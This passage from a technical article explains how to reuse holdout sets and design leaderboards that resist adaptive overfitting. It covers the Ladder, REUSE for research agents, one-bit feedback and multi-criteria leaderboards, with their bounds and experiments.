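For comparison, the general bound after 1,000 full scores was 68 points. But many real improvements are smaller than one point, and a test with a two-point margin would usually reject them. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is false. Measuring a successful model's accuracy also requires another holdout.

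The two methods exhaust the holdout for different reasons. Thresholdout's budget falls when a result from the training data turns out to be wrong, so it suits careful analysts whose results usually hold up. The Generic Holdout is better for a long search in which nearly everything fails. Nakkiran and Błasiok also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a journal withholds part of a shared dataset and uses it to check each paper that has passed review. The holdout then lasts until the journal has caught a few false findings. SparseValidate, also by Dwork and colleagues, uses the same counting argument and needs no noise either.

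### Uptake since 2015

There is little sign that developers use Thresholdout routinely. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* called it an "intriguing solution" for medical studies, which rarely have enough patients for several test sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a more recent guide for biomedical researchers, instead recommends keeping some cases in a "lockbox" for a single final test, and setting up a new lockbox with fresh data whenever a test result has influenced the model.

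Yes-or-no answers have recently attracted interest because research agents can make hundreds of attempts on one benchmark. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for agents that repeatedly modify a machine-learning system. After each round, the agent learns only which proposed change, if any, the evaluator accepted. REUSE divides the permitted error probability among all possible sequences of decisions. With eight proposals per round and three earlier acceptances, there are about 660 million such sequences by round 200, but the required evidence grows only with the logarithm of that number.

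Sun and colleagues let a language model propose changes to a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds, and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds for each size of evaluation set. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on 50,000 separate examples. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

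## Leaderboards that reveal less

A competition leaderboard mainly has to show how good the best model so far is, which is easier than answering every possible question about the test set. The theorems that limit efficient methods of answering adaptive queries don't cover this easier task. Blum and Hardt took advantage of this in the Ladder, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far.

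### The Ladder

The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ before the competition and then treats each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its accuracy on the hidden test set.
2. If the accuracy exceeds the published best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a step of one percentage point, a short run might look like this:

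| Submission | Test accuracy | Accuracy to exceed | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | – | 84% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 85% | 86% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 87% | 86% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 87% | 87% |

Submission 4 scored higher than submission 3 on the test set, but the developer gets the same response as for a complete failure. Combining random labellings by majority vote requires knowing about small differences like this one, and so does improving a model a little at a time.

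Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard by its largest error at any point in the competition. If $p_i$ is the population accuracy of submission $i$ and $R_t$ is the published best after $t$ submissions, the leaderboard error is

$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\;\Big|\max_{1\le i\le t} p_i - R_t\Big|$$

The Ladder keeps this error small because its feedback can take few different courses. Every new record raises the published score by at least $\eta$, so with a step of one point there can be only about 100 records, however many models people submit. Between records the feedback never changes. To write down everything the developers have learned, we only have to list which submissions set a record and what score the organiser published for each. This gives at most

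$$\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}$$

possible histories for $k$ submissions. Each history leads to one particular next model, so the union bound can cover all the models that developers might have submitted. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the leaderboard error is at most

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{(1/\eta+2)\ln(4k/\eta) + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A smaller step makes the published scores more precise but allows more possible histories. The best compromise is a step of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which gives an error of the same order. With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 submissions, the error bound is about 16 points, compared with 68 when developers see every full score. The 16-point bound rises to only 19 points for a million submissions.

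Sixteen points is still a weak guarantee, and it requires a step of five or six points, which would hide nearly all progress in a real competition. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even if nobody adapts to the scores.

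The simplest arrangement for a competition with many teams is a separate Ladder for each team, but someone with several accounts can then collect feedback from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require a test set ten times as large. For organisers who can't enforce a rule against multiple accounts, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking and comparing every submission with those places from the top down, whoever sent it.

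### Letting the data set the step

No single step suits a whole competition, because early improvements are usually large and later ones small. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a second version with no step to choose. It compares a new submission with the record holder example by example and calculates $s$, the standard deviation of the differences. The new submission sets a record if it is better by more than $s/\sqrt n$, one standard error of the mean difference.

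The required improvement is smaller when the models are similar. On 10,000 examples, it is about 0.14 points if 2% of the examples are answered correctly by exactly one of the two models, and about 0.41 points if 17% are. The organiser can publish a record-setting score almost exactly, because the protection comes mainly from publishing scores rarely.

No proof supports this version. The rule resembles a significance test at the lenient 15% level and doesn't correct for running the test hundreds of times. Adaptive reuse also violates the significance test's assumption that the submission is independent of the test examples. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that their use of the test is "primarily heuristic".

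The Ladder nevertheless withstood the majority-vote attack in a simulation with 4,000 coin-flip labels. Most random labellings got no new score, so the attacker could combine only those that had set records. Records are rare even when a labelling doesn't have to beat the previous best by a set margin. The chance that the $t$th labelling is the best so far is $1/t$, so only about 7.5 of 1,000 random labellings set a record on average, while exact scores would let the attacker use all 1,000. The Ladder's published score was no further from the truth than the best score among the same number of random labellings would be by luck.

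The other experiment tested whether the Ladder would distort the rankings in an ordinary competition. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality and recalculated the rankings with the parameter-free rule. Within the top ten, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped in the private ranking, and those in fifth to seventh place changed order in the public ranking. These changes are smaller than the noise in the scores. After correction for the number of comparisons, the leader of the public ranking was significantly better on the private data than only the entries in eighth and ninth place.

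This shows that the Ladder would have lost little accuracy, but not that it would have prevented any overfitting, because hardly any had occurred in that competition. The teams had also seen Kaggle's ordinary scores while they worked. With less feedback they might have submitted different models, better or worse, and we can't determine which by replaying old submissions.

### Adding noise to the Ladder

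In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the Ladder's worst-case error by adding random noise to the comparison with the record, and again to any score the leaderboard publishes. Using the link between differential privacy and accuracy, he proved that the leaderboard error is at most of order $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the original Ladder. Halving the bound therefore takes about 5.7 times as many examples instead of eight.

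Random labellings soon stop setting records on the original Ladder, but an attacker can get around this if some questions are easy. Suppose the attacker knows the answers to half of the test. In the first submission, the attacker deliberately answers that half wrong and guesses the other half. In each later submission, the attacker corrects some of the wrong answers and guesses the other half again. The corrections lift every submission above the last record, so the organiser keeps publishing scores, and each score shows how accurate the latest guesses were. Hardt used this idea to prove that no leaderboard can beat $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores it publishes are usually very close to the actual test scores. He counts both earlier versions of the Ladder among such leaderboards.

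Adding noise to leaderboard scores makes it harder to tell which guesses were lucky. In Hardt's simulations of the plain majority vote, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random labelling's score removed most of the false gain. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, that is 1.5 percentage points of noise. By the earlier formulas, it would lower the score of a 1,000-labelling vote from 60% to about 53%.

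The proof uses much more cautious settings. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, a new model must beat the record by about 52 points. Hardt chose these settings to prove the theorem and says they may not suit practical use, so the improvement from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$ matters mostly for theory.

The $n^{-0.4}$ error rate may also be hard to improve. Hardt showed that an accurate leaderboard can be used to answer arbitrary adaptive queries, by hiding each query in a series of submissions that keep setting records. A leaderboard accurate to 2.5 points over 400 submissions could answer six such queries to within 5 points. Any leaderboard with a better rate would therefore have improved on the best methods then known for answering adaptive queries. Hardt conjectured that $n^{-1/2}$ is possible.

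### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues gave research agents one-bit feedback, with no published scores. A new model counts as an improvement if it beats the best one so far by any amount. Instead of requiring a margin, this version limits the number of attempts, $T$, and improvements, $K$. Its guarantee is much easier to calculate than the Ladder's.

Everything the developer learns from the holdout is a list of yeses and noes. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the $j$th improvement, the other $j-1$ improvements can have fallen anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ attempts, so the number of possible histories is at most

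$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

Each of these histories leads to one particular model. We can divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally among the $K$ improvements and apply the union bound to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the score of every record-setting model is then within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KN_j/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its population accuracy. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margins are:

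| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Allowing for fourteen million histories only doubles the margin. If the developer saw 50 full scores, the general bound would be 20.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance. Even if the organiser set no limit on improvements, there would be only $2^{49}$ histories, and the margin would be 6.1 points.

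The margins shrink further with an inequality that accounts for high accuracy. Bertran and colleagues obtained margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on their five classification tasks. Validation scores differed from scores on a separate holdout by 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins.

### Accepting only real improvements

The one-bit rule accepts any model that does better on the holdout, so some of the reported improvements are luck. A program that repeatedly modifies itself needs a stricter rule, because it builds each new version on the last accepted one. With REUSE, the method by Sun and colleagues, the agent learns only which of its changes the evaluator accepted. The method is meant to ensure, with 95% probability, that every change accepted during an entire run is a real improvement.

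REUSE uses a paired sign test, which compares the new system with the current one on the same examples and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Let $n_+$ be the number of examples that only the new system gets right, $n_-$ the number that only the current system gets right, and $M$ their sum. If the new system is no better, each of these $M$ examples favours it with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin flips.

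The evaluator accepts the change only if this p-value is small enough, and the threshold depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. Suppose the agent proposes $K$ changes per round and the evaluator has accepted $a$ of them before round $t$. The acceptances could have fallen in any $a$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, with any of $K$ proposals each time, so there are $\binom{t-1}{a}K^a$ possible histories. REUSE gives each comparison in each history an error budget of

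$$\delta_{t,a} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(a+1)(a+2)\,\binom{t-1}{a}K^{a+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error for the whole run, here 5%. Adding up these budgets over all proposals, histories and rounds gives at most $\alpha$, because $\frac{1}{1\cdot2}+\frac{1}{2\cdot3}+\frac{1}{3\cdot4}+\dots = 1$. Half of each budget goes to the sign test, and the other half to a lower confidence bound on the size of the improvement.

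The drawback is that later changes need stronger evidence. Suppose the two systems disagree on 100 of 2,000 evaluation examples. The table shows how many of those 100 the new system must get right.

| Stage of the search | Wins needed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| First test, one proposal per round | 63 | 1.3 points |
| Fourth test after two acceptances, one proposal per round | 71 | 2.1 points |
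| Round 200 after three acceptances, eight proposals per round | 91 | 4.1 points |

If the systems disagree on a share $d$ of examples, the smallest real gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about $\sqrt{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,a})/n}$. Quadrupling the size of the evaluation set halves this minimum. Sun and colleagues prove that for one class of threshold rules, the threshold has to rise at a comparable rate. If it rises too slowly, an agent that sees only the decisions can eventually get a worthless change accepted. Their proof uses scores that can take many values, so it doesn't settle whether every rule for right-or-wrong answers has the same problem.

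### What REUSE achieved on Covertype

The 200-round experiment by Sun and colleagues used the Covertype dataset, and the classifier had to tell one type of tree cover from all the others. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated the proposals. The table gives totals or averages for the 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. A false change is one that brought no improvement on separate examples.

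| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted | False | Final gain in accuracy | Overstatement of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, building on the current system | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Highest score, building on one of the four best systems | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Strict test, error divided among 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
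| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

The simplest rule reached almost the same accuracy as REUSE despite 75 false acceptances, so these errors did little damage to the final classifier. They would matter more to someone who needed to know which changes had worked, or whose bad changes were harder to undo.

The comparison also makes the accounting over histories look better than it is. REUSE first screened proposals on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten further runs it used the evaluation set about four times per run, so it never had to meet a threshold nearly as high as the one for round 200. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that tested one proposal on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false acceptances either, but it accepted only one change per run with 2,000 evaluation examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Much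 of REUSE's progress therefore probably came from its large supply of development data.

The final test does catch mistakes when the screening is poor. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening. With 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine proposals that brought no real gain and accepted 47 others. When they removed the test and accepted every proposal that passed the screening, six proposals with no real gain got through in ten runs, though final accuracy was similar.

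A high threshold for accepting improvements also rejects small real gains. The smallest improvement REUSE accepted in the main experiment was 1.2 points with 2,000 evaluation examples and 0.34 points with 10,000. In the ten further runs, the total improvement REUSE could guarantee averaged 0.74 points, compared with a measured gain of 6.38 points.

### When many models can be best

The Ladder and its successors rely on everyone agreeing which model is best. Some leaderboards instead report several scores and let users choose how to weight them. Allouah and Duchi proved that this choice can remove most of the Ladder's protection.

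They give an example with two criteria, restated here in terms of accuracy. Three models arrive one after another:

| Model | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B | Equal weights | Task B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

If the leaderboard always uses equal weights, model 2 sets a record and model 3 doesn't. But if users can choose the weights, model 3 is best by 30 points for anyone who cares only about task B, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about all three models.

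Allouah and Duchi define a benchmark's frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats every earlier one by a given margin under some permitted weighting of the benchmark's tasks. With a single fixed weighting and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, since accuracy can rise by 10 points at most ten times. If users may look at any one of $d$ tasks but not combine them, the capacity is $10d+1$. If they may combine the tasks freely, it can grow exponentially with $d$.

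A long sequence of this kind lets an analyst ask arbitrary questions about the test set. The analyst prepares models that are each the best under some weighting, and makes a small part of each model's score depend on the answer to a new query. When the analyst requests a model's weighting, the leaderboard has to report that model's score accurately, which reveals the answer. Reporting only the winner's name doesn't prevent this, because the analyst can submit two versions of a model, one containing the query and the other a known value, and see which wins. Repeating this with different known values narrows down the answer.

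For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the number of test examples needed for $k$ submissions is of order $\log k$, as with the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, the number of examples needed is of order $\sqrt k$, the same as for arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by about 32. The theorem doesn't give useful constants, so an organiser can't use it to decide whether five or ten criteria are too many.

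Allouah and Duchi also designed a leaderboard for this setting, the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a noisy copy of a model's scores only if, under at least one permitted weighting, the model beats all the retained models by a margin. It has to check every permitted weighting, including those nobody has requested yet. Otherwise it might discard model 3 while users were interested in task A, then give the wrong answer to the first user who asked about task B. The frontier capacity limits how often the Frontier Ladder releases new information. Organisers can therefore make a test set last longer by permitting fewer weightings, but some users then can't make the comparison they need.

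### The attack on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi's attack with random routers shows how large the difference can be on real benchmarks. The table gives the results of 250 trials on each of their four collections of tests. A false winner is a combined router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Feedback | False winners, average | Range over the four collections | Gap between published and held-out best score |
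|---|---|---|---|
| Record totals only | 49% | 1% to 76% | 4.1 points |
| Task-by-task scores | 95% | 88% to 100% | 8.4 points |

(The gap is the largest one during a trial. Nine trials in ten stayed below the figure for their collection, and the table averages those figures.)

The combined router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. It was the only submission that depended on earlier feedback, so the attack did not require a long series of adjustments.

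Publishing only record totals was also far from safe. This leaderboard gave less protection than the Ladder because it published exact scores and accepted new records by any margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on one of the collections, HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8% for record totals, but only from 93% to 67% for task-by-task scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid some real improvements.

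These rates come from a deliberate attack with thousands of random submissions, and the researchers chose pairs of models that made different mistakes so that routing between them would matter. An ordinary developer who looks at ten task scores and fixes the weakest one may overfit much less. Allouah and Duchi note that to find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons had guided later models, then test those models on new questions.
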